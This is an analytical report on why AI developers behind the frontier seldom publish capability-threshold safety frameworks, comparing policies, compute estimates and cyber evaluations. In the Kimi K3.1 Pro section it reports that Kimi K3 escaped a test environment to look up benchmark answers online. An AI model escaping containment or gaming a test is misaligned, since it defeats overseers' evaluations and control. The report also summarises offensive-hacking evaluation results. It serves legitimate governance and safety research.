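# Why AI developers behind the frontier rarely adopt capability-threshold safety frameworks

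## Capability-threshold frameworks and what other developers publish instead

A capability-threshold framework is a published policy in which an AI company lists dangerous abilities its models might acquire, describes how it will test for them, and commits in advance to a response if a model has them. Companies use various names for these policies, including "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first example that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

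Most AI developers have no capability-threshold framework. The twelve that have one include the best-known American companies at the frontier, meaning the group of most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They include only a few developers behind the frontier, which train or adapt general-purpose models clearly less capable than the best available. None of the twelve is Japanese, Indian or Russian. Developers in those countries tend to publish ethics principles (statements of values such as fairness and transparency) or rules for people who use their products. Few have said why they don't adopt capability-threshold frameworks, so most explanations are observers' inferences.

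### How a framework works

A capability-threshold framework starts with a threat model, an account of how someone with access to an AI model could cause a catastrophe. According to METR, the three most common threats are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

For each threat, a developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a response. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, so help that rival models already give still counts towards the threshold.

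The company then has to test whether a model has the ability. It may use question sets from biologists, or trials that compare novices with and without the model. A low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability if it refused to answer or the testers gave up early. Careful testers therefore use a version of the model without the usual refusals and give it tools, which is called elicitation.

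If the model reaches the threshold, the company must have safeguards ready. Some protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could run without any of the developer's controls. Others limit what users can get out of the model, such as filters on requests and answers, checks on who gets access, and monitoring for misuse. The final part of the framework is a condition for halting if the safeguards are not good enough. Meta, for example, wrote that it would stop development of a model that reached its "critical" threshold if it could not mitigate the risk.

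*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the logic of these frameworks in terms from established risk management. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for danger, such as a score on a biology test. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. In a full if-then commitment, if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one, and if it can't, the company should pause.

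Few real documents are that complete. All twelve on METR's list include deployment safeguards and eleven include security measures for model weights, but only nine have capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and Nvidia do not). Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven commit to proper elicitation. Strictly speaking, only nine of METR's twelve "frontier AI safety policies" are capability-threshold frameworks, so anyone who counts adopters should say whether they mean the twelve or the nine.

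### An if-then clause beside an ethics principle

OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks of severe harm. Preferred Networks, a Japanese company that develops the PLaMo family of language models, includes a "Risk-readiness" principle in its *AI Governance*, which promises, "We will consider all risks as much as our imagination can foresee."

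An outsider can check whether OpenAI tested the model in this category, whether it rated the model High, and whether it described safeguards before release. If OpenAI released a model it had rated High without safeguards, anyone could point to the breach. But outsiders cannot check how OpenAI decides what counts as "meaningful" help or when it has minimized a risk sufficiently. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading companies, objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisers.

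It is hard to think of an event that would breach the Preferred Networks principle, since the company could imagine a risk, consider it, and release the model anyway. The same policy contains a commitment that is easier to check, to disclose what a technology can and cannot do, which a reader could compare with the documents that accompany a new model. But neither principle has a trigger or ties a finding to an action.

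The contrast is easy to overstate, because if-then clauses often don't commit a company to a definite action. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" appeared where a company would have to do something burdensome. The criteria are strict for such a young field, but a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

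A developer may do more internally than its public documents show. In slides from March 2025, Preferred Networks (2025) described a hierarchy of internal rules, from its AI Policy through a governance policy to a quality guideline for individual projects. Each project records whether it can follow the guideline and why. A risk and compliance committee under the chief executive oversees the system. The company also assessed risks when it released its language models and concluded that it needed stronger AI governance. Some of this resembles the governance half of a capability-threshold framework, but outsiders cannot see the results or know what result would have stopped a release.

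### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the closest thing to a worldwide invitation to write a framework. The companies that signed agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. They agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not.

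Sixteen companies signed at the start: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The twenty companies come from the United States, Canada, France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and China.

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows twelve signatories with a published framework and six without: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two published different kinds of document: IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung issued a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. The total seems not to have changed since. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, still counted twelve in early 2026, and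 in July the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had no framework.

All twelve companies that published frameworks signed the Seoul commitments, either at the summit or afterwards. Signing can't fully explain why they published, since Anthropic had released its framework eight months before the summit. Companies that already planned to write a framework also had good reason to sign.

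The commitments cover only "frontier AI", which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). A signatory whose models are clearly weaker could argue that it has nothing to apply a framework to. It is less clear whether that also excuses it from publishing one, because the opening undertaking includes the promise to publish and makes no exception for companies that have fallen behind.

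### What six developers publish

The table compares two Japanese developers with four companies, one French and three Chinese, that the Future of Life Institute examined using evidence up to June 2026. "None found" means that no published framework with that element was found, though the company may still address it internally.

| Developer | Safety document | Date | Capability threshold | Test of the model | Consequence |
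| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sakana AI (Japan) | Usage Policy | June 2026 | None found | None found | Binds users, not the developer |
| Preferred Networks (Japan) | AI Policy | Undated | None found | Internal risk assessment at release | None found |
| Mistral AI (France) | Framework: none found | July 2026 index | None found | Graded F for risk assessment | None found |
| Z.ai (China) | Framework: none found | July 2026 index | None found | Graded F for risk assessment | None found |
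| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Framework: none found | July 2026 index | None found | Graded F for risk assessment | None found |
| DeepSeek (China) | Framework: none found | July 2026 index | None found | Graded F for risk assessment | None found |

Other large Japanese technology companies publish documents similar to Preferred Networks' policy. Rakuten's *Responsible AI* describes responsible AI as a combination of a code of ethics, operational guidelines and governance. LY Corporation's *Basic Policy on AI Ethics* commits the company to using AI for world peace and a sustainable society. The evidence for India and Russia is thinner. No company from either country signed at Seoul or appears on METR's list, but one could have published a document in a local language that METR never indexed.

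Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, is the most instructive case in the table because its policy covers several of the dangers for which frontier companies write thresholds. Sakana AI's *Usage Policy* (2026) bans developing chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and disrupting critical infrastructure. These bans place the duty on the customer, whereas OpenAI's clause on biological weapons requires OpenAI to act once its model can help a novice. Sakana's policy also forbids users to run tests or security evaluations on the service without written approval, so an independent researcher would need the company's consent to measure the model's dangerous abilities.

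Those abilities may be substantial. In June 2026 Sakana AI released Fugu Ultra, a system that passes work to a pool of other companies' models and combines their answers. The company's *Sakana Fugu* reports that it performs on par with Anthropic's strongest models of the time. A version for cybersecurity followed, and the company's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports a success rate of 86.9% on CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent analyses large codebases to verify real vulnerabilities. Customers must apply for access and state what they want it for, and staff review each application by hand.

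Vetted access of this kind is a deployment safeguard, and several frontier companies rely on it. But Sakana published the benchmark score as evidence of a good product, while under a framework a developer could use a similar score to help decide whether the model had crossed a cyber threshold. Customers and regulators can't tell what result would have led Sakana to tighten access further or withhold the model.

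The same goes for Sakana's research on AI that improves itself, for which it founded a laboratory in 2026. Automated AI research is one of METR's three common threats. According to heise's *AIs that program themselves*, Sakana has itself named risks, for example that a system's changes to itself might pass benchmarks but fail in practice. The article also says that Sakana has promised "verifiable safety mechanisms" and the publication of negative results. These promises go beyond a statement of values, and they would become a threshold if Sakana said what degree of self-improvement calls for which mechanism.

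Sakana AI has given a reason for leaving rules to others in one area, the military use of its products. In its defence policy, the company says that Japanese law already restricts the armed forces and arms exports, and that the company "does not need to reinvent the wheel". Sakana has not given this as its reason for having no capability-threshold framework.

### The leading frameworks in 2026

A developer that decided to copy a framework in 2026 would have to choose which version to copy, because the frameworks keep changing. Anthropic, which started the practice, made the largest change. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the measures were not ready. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that language.

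The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a table of capability thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. For a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic plans to maintain its existing filters, access controls and security. It thinks the industry should go further and make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The gap between the company's plans and its industry recommendations widens at the higher thresholds. Security against the theft of model weights by well-resourced attackers is now mainly an industry recommendation.

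Anthropic's justification is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, also report the argument that the old design gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any developer that later adopted the if-then form would have the same incentive.

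In exchange, Anthropic agreed to disclose more. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall judgement of the danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also still promises to delay under some conditions. If it has a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong case for safety. If every rival with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match them or delay. If a developer well behind the frontier copied these two promises word for word, neither would ever take effect. The only clause about competitors that would affect such a developer is the mildest, a promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard where the cost is comparable.

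Anthropic had published four more versions by 8 July. Much of the revision concerns the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, merged it into one in version 3.0, clarified it in April 2026 and revised it again in July, saying that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A smaller company can reasonably wonder which definition to adopt when the company with the longest experience has changed its own so often.

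Observers disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but came to see it more favourably. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest limit to a promise the company would not have kept. Their argument seems right about Anthropic's candour, but it does less to answer their other worry, that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will adopt the weaker promise and skip the Risk Reports.

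The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Over the same period, these companies and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the European Union and the United States approached. The pledge to pause was the hardest part of a framework to imitate. Now that it is weaker, a late adopter that copies a leading framework commits to less, but also gets less credit for it.

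### The competing explanations

There are seven possible explanations for why developers behind the frontier rarely adopt capability-threshold frameworks. Their models may be too weak to reach any threshold. They may think of safety as a property of products. They may build on a foreign base model (a general-purpose model from another developer) and leave the dangerous-capability tests to whoever trained it. They may doubt the thresholds themselves, face only non-binding guidance at home, feel little pressure from summits and trade partners, or find the work too expensive. The evidence that could distinguish these explanations comes mostly from comparisons. If weak models are the reason, companies should adopt frameworks as their models catch up, and a weak developer with a framework, or a strong one without, is evidence against this explanation. If law or outside pressure is the reason,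 a company should change course when a rule or an invitation arrives, even if its models haven't improved; G42 and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments but acted differently afterward. If reliance on foreign models is the reason, developers that train from scratch should behave differently from similarly capable developers that adapt someone else's model. A product focus, or doubt about thresholds, should show in what companies write, as it may have at Samsung and Cohere. Cost is the easiest explanation to test because METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a ready-made draft that begins with cheap preliminary tests. If drafting and early testing were the main expense, some developers behind the frontier should have used it.

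## Distance from the most capable models

The simplest explanation is that these developers' models are too weak to reach any capability threshold, so a framework's promises would never take effect. This is mostly an inference by observers. *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base*, Preferred Networks' documentation page for one of its recent models, warns that the model may give inaccurate or biased answers and asks anyone who builds on it to do their own safety testing. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* and *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, which document two flagship models from the Russian bank Sber, cover the models' architecture, training and test scores. None of these pages mentions dangerous-capability thresholds, even to say that the model is below them.

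Being behind the most capable models is a good reason not to adopt a framework only if a developer's models are well behind and that makes them safe. Most of them clearly are well behind, but it is much less certain that this makes them safe, because leading companies set many of their thresholds at fixed levels of ability, which a slower developer can reach later.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. Companies seldom publish it, but anyone can estimate it from two figures that they often do publish:

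C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that it processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

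PLaMo-100B, an older Preferred Networks model, is a good check because it is "dense", meaning that it uses all of its parameters for every token. Abe, Chubachi and colleagues (2024) report in *PLaMo-100B* that they trained it from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (100 × 10^9 parameters) × (2 × 10^12 tokens) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 12% of 10^25, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and about 1% of 10^26, the threshold in an American executive order that President Trump has since revoked. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, already falls into the European category.

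Most newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. Sarvam-105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, has 105 billion parameters, but only 10.3 billion are active, according to Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* reports 12 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Using all 105 billion parameters in the formula would give a figure ten times too high and make Sarvam appear close to the European line.

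GigaChat 3 Ultra's training compute is harder to estimate. *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, from Sber's salute-developers, lists 36 billion active parameters out of 702 billion but doesn't give the total number of training tokens. SourceForge's product listing, *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, gives 14 trillion tokens, while *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview*, from the cloud vendor immers.cloud, gives more than 20 trillion. Neither is a strong source, so a range is safer than a single number.

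| Model | Developer's country | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLaMo 3 31B | Japan | 31 billion | 1.5 trillion | 2.8 × 10^23 | 3% |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | Japan | 8.6 billion | 12 trillion | 6.2 × 10^23 | 6% |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 | 7% |
| PLaMo-100B | Japan | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
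| GigaChat 3 Ultra | Russia | 36 billion | 14 to 20 trillion | 3.0 to 4.3 × 10^24 | 30 to 43% |
| Kimi K2 | China | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |

The figures for LLM-jp-4, a model from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, come from JST's *NII develops new domestic LL trained on a high-quality corpus* (2026) and are based on the assumption that the institute trained the model on its whole corpus once. The figures for Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2*.

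None of these models reaches half of 10^25 FLOP, and most of their developers are limited more by computing power than by data. Caputo put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens at the start of 2025, and Sarvam AI, Sber and the Japanese institute are not far from that. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 111 billion active parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP, and about ten times as many to reach 10^26. Sarvam-105B has a tenth of the 111 billion, and GigaChat 3 Ultra has a third. Training a model with more active parameters on the same text takes proportionally more chips, or more time on them.

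### Measured capability

Test scores are more direct evidence of what a model can do, although most of the published scores for PLaMo, Sarvam and GigaChat come from the developers. Sber compares GigaChat 3.5 Ultra with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2025 (anyone can download and run its trained parameters). Across fifteen tests, GigaChat averages 60.1 and DeepSeek 61.0. Several of the tests are in Russian, so the averages slightly overstate GigaChat's relative ability. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests models on command-line tasks, GigaChat scores 13.5 and DeepSeek 29.2. This larger gap is probably more relevant here, because command-line work is closer to hacking than Russian general knowledge is.

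How far a model lags behind the frontier depends a lot on the skill being tested. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of Kimi K2, alongside GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship. Kimi scored 89.3% to GPT-5's 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, but only 40% to GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A single number for distance from the frontier would hide this difference, and the hacking score matters more for a safety framework.

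Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag in months by comparing the release date of a new open-weight model with that of the closed model that performed about as well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag is therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI considers the result on simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models, since it didn't try to get the most out of them. For capabilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, based on external data.

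These figures describe the best open-weight models. Developers in Japan, India and Russia are further back, and AISI has not published a lag for them. If GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is about as good as DeepSeek V3.2, and the best open models of that time trailed closed ones by four to ten months, then GigaChat is about level with closed models from the first eight months of 2025, when leading developers began to add safeguards against biological weapons. This rough guess relies on Sber's own scores and assumes that DeepSeek V3.2 was a leading open model. GigaChat would rank lower on command-line work.

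### How a small training run can produce a capable model

The two measures of distance can rank models differently. By the estimates above, Sarvam-105B took about a quarter as much compute as GigaChat 3 Ultra. Yet Sarvam AI reports 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, while Sber reports 78.4% for GigaChat 3 Ultra. The companies ran these tests themselves and may have used different methods, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap of twenty points.

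Much of the difference probably comes from computation at the time of use. Sarvam-105B is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, and 6 × N × D doesn't include the computation for those steps. Sber's developers note that the GigaChat 3 models are not specialised reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in AI increasingly come from computation at the time of use and from other techniques that developers apply after initial training, although larger training runs still help.

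Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can hide even more compute. Preferred Networks made the 31-billion-parameter PLaMo 3 this way. The table lists 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP for that model, but its teacher was a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. If the teacher was dense, its training took another 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the teacher once over the student's 1.5 trillion tokens would add about 3.6 × 10^23, at two operations per parameter per token. The total would be ten times the figure in the table. Outsiders can calculate this because Preferred Networks disclosed the teacher. If a developer imitates another company's model without saying so, outsiders can count only the compute used to train the student. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert" distillation of Anthropic's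 Fable model. Whether or not the allegation is true, distillation of this kind would let a developer approach the frontier with far less training compute than frontier developers use.

Better data has a similar effect. Sber trained its GigaChat 3 models on about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, including mathematics problems with solutions and programming tasks with automatic tests. The estimate leaves out the compute used by the models that helped produce this material.

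Developers can also improve a model through post-training, which is further training on particular skills after the model has learned from a large body of text. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 (training it further on a smaller set of data). In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat every other model on CyberGym, the vulnerability test on which Sakana AI also reports a high score. Sber's models also improved quickly. Between GigaChat 3.1 Ultra and 3.5 Ultra, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 8.6% to 42.6%, while the number of active parameters fell from 36 billion to 28 billion. Sber added a new stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for version 3.5, but it also changed the architecture and has not published a token count, so it isn't clear how much of the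 gain came from the reinforcement learning.

A shortage of chips may even push developers towards these methods. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said the company couldn't afford simply to scale up compute, which "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, 2026). Caputo objects that laws built on 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP assume larger initial training runs are the main source of new abilities. The same objection applies to a developer that treats a low FLOP count as proof of safety. A low count shows that the company used less compute than the leaders in one stage of training. It is some evidence of a weaker model, but test scores are much better evidence.

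### Fixed thresholds and relative ones

Whether a developer behind the frontier can ignore thresholds depends on how companies define them. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses a baseline of 2021 tools, so it does not move as other models improve. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, cover only models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and that bar rises whenever a leading company releases a better model.

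Suppose the ability of the best model at time t, F(t), keeps rising, and a slower developer is always τ months behind, so that its own ability is L(t) = F(t − τ). If the best model reaches a fixed threshold at time t₀, the slower developer reaches it at t₀ + τ. But if a rule applies only when L(t) is at least F(t), the slower developer never meets it, no matter how dangerous its model becomes in absolute terms. Someone could still defend this relative rule by arguing that the slower developer's model has little marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the risk from existing models and tools, but that wouldn't show that the model is weak.

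In 2025, leading developers reached some of their fixed thresholds or could no longer rule out that they had. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with its ChatGPT agent in July. A developer seven months behind Anthropic would reach the same level in December 2025, and one eighteen months behind would reach it in November 2026.

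Developers differ in which capabilities they build as well as in how fast they advance. A company that builds a model for Japanese business documents may never give it much skill in virology or hacking, however far behind the frontier it is overall. AISI says its own results cover only hacking and support no inference about other dangers. So one has to look at each danger separately.

In hacking, the best models behind the frontier have reached a level that a leading developer had earlier treated as dangerous. OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. Four months later, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed comparably on short hacking tasks. Its developer, Z.ai, had published no framework that would have required a response. Because GLM-5.2 is open-weight, Z.ai also could not monitor the model's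 users or withdraw it after release.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, went further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British and American institutes ran together. They gave the model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asked it to write working attacks. It never ran code of its own choosing, which is the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

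Kimi K3 is well behind by these averages, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that, once someone gives it a way in, it can attack small and weakly defended company systems on its own. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance, someone who makes ten attempts has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. One success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate that rate precisely, and in a real network the failed attempts might alert a defender, which the simulation didn't allow for. Even so, a low average can mislead, because an attacker who can repeat a cheap attack needs only one success.

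The attempts can be very cheap. AISI estimated that one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, finds that the distance to the frontier may be shrinking on some long tasks, but that the strongest closed models remain clearly more reliable on the hardest ones.

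The position on biological weapons is less certain. AISI's trends report finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing experimental protocols. The best open-weight models generally lag by four to eight months, so they have probably passed the level at which Anthropic and OpenAI first added safeguards in 2025. But this is inferred from general ability, and the hacking results show how much a model's lag can vary between fields. A trial that measured how much such a model helps novices would be far better evidence.

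The case is weaker still for PLaMo, Sarvam and GigaChat. AISI and CAISI included no Japanese, Indian or Russian model in these hacking tests, and the developers highlight scores in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and local languages. Their models may well be below every threshold, but nobody can confirm this from public results.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and this time it reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the decision came amid growing concern about AI-powered attacks. Kimi K3 had also drawn attention in August by escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

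Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, and trained another version on the unfiltered data to measure the difference. On its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

The cut was small compared with the overall improvement. Without it, the score would have risen by 57 points from one model to the next. Moonshot gave up 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, and the model it released still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

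According to Constantin, Moonshot made the cut to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, a standard that depends on what other developers have released. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut Kimi would have set a new high for open models, and the released version did not. A company with a fixed threshold would have asked whether a model that solves 81% of these tasks is too dangerous to publish, regardless of what DeepSeek had done. Moonshot's rule could also fail over time if every developer followed it, since each could move up to the level of the last release and none would have to stop. Even so, the cut is the clearest case of a developer behind the frontier measuring a dangerous ability and weakening its own product as a result.

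Removing the data has an advantage over most other safeguards for an open-weight model. AISI points out that a developer loses its filters and monitoring once it publishes the weights, and that users can often undo training to refuse harmful requests. Adding knowledge the model never acquired is harder, though someone with the right data and enough compute could try. All the figures are Moonshot's own, and the test is not public.

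The case also shows that a model that is weak at release may not stay weak. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, in which Moonshot used substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The initial training run, which the formula measures, apparently stayed the same while the hacking score more than doubled. Few outsiders could pay for post-training on that scale, but Moonshot had announced that it would release Kimi K3's weights in July, so another well-funded developer could have used the same starting point.

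The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's earlier poor hacking results. That is plausible, because closed models often refuse to write attacks, so a model trained on their answers would see few examples. But this explanation is now less reassuring, because if distillation was the cause, Moonshot overcame the weakness within about three months.

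### Which developers the explanation fits

Distance from the frontier explains the lack of frameworks at the Japanese, Indian and Russian developers reasonably well. Their compute estimates are low, and Sber's own scores put its flagship close to a Chinese model from late 2025. A company may also go without a framework because it assumes, without checking, that its models are too weak to need one, so the explanation could be right about a developer's motives even where the assumption is wrong. But weaker models don't prevent a company from writing a safety framework, since Naver and Cohere are also behind the frontier and both have published one. Neither framework includes capability thresholds.

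This explanation fits the Chinese developers less well, because some of them have nearly caught up. Moonshot reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Yet neither Moonshot nor Z.ai is among the twelve companies on METR's list. Both have acted on a specific danger. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Moonshot cut its training data. Getting closer to the frontier seems to have given these companies a reason to test for hacking and respond to what they found, but they haven't yet published what test results would make them act again.

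If a developer is far behind the frontier, that distance would be a much stronger reason for not adopting a framework if the developer published evidence of it. Sarvam AI already reports scores in mathematics and web research, and Sber reports dozens of scores for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. Adding a hacking test and a biology test would let outsiders see how far below a threshold the models are. Developers would have to repeat the tests after each major round of post-training, since Moonshot's score rose from 33.3% to 81% between consecutive releases.

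## Safety of products and services instead of models

A company that sees itself as a maker of products may test how its search engine or phones affect customers without assessing whether the underlying model could help a terrorist. This explanation is an outsider's guess for most developers behind the frontier, but Naver, the South Korean search company, has given its own reasons. Its 2024 safety framework covered AI models, and in July 2026 it published a version that covers services instead. Naver's reasons are good ones for assessing services but much weaker ones for no longer assessing models. Several larger product companies have kept thresholds for their models.

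### One model in two products

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and builds both a shopping agent and a chatbot on it. Naver has roughly these two kinds of product, though the shared model is hypothetical. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Launches AI Agent That Helps With Personalized Shopping* covers the February 2026 test version of the company's Shopping AI Agent. AI Tab, its conversational search service, opened to all users at the end of June.

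Under a capability-threshold framework, testers evaluate the model separately from any product to find out whether it can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer must apply the full safeguards, even if it only plans to use the model in a shopping agent. The safeguards still matter in that case because a thief who copies the weights gets the whole model without the shopping app around it, and a persistent user can sometimes get the agent to answer questions that have nothing to do with shopping.

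In a service-level assessment, the company starts with the product and asks whom it might harm. The shopping agent could order the wrong item, recommend a faulty heater, give a customer's address to the wrong seller or show worse offers to some groups of people. Assessors have little reason to ask it about viruses. They would test the chatbot on a wider range of topics, because people ask chatbots about health and money, and a few ask about weapons. The same model could therefore need many more safeguards in the chatbot than in the shopping agent.

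The table shows which risks each assessment would probably find.

| Risk | Test of the model | Assessment of the shopping agent | Assessment of the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with a biological weapon | Yes | Unlikely | Only if testers are skilled and persistent |
| Misuse of stolen weights | Yes | No | No |
| Leak of a customer's address | No | Yes | Yes, if the chatbot can see it |
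| Unwanted purchase | No | Yes | Does not arise |
| Bad medical advice | No | Does not arise | Yes |

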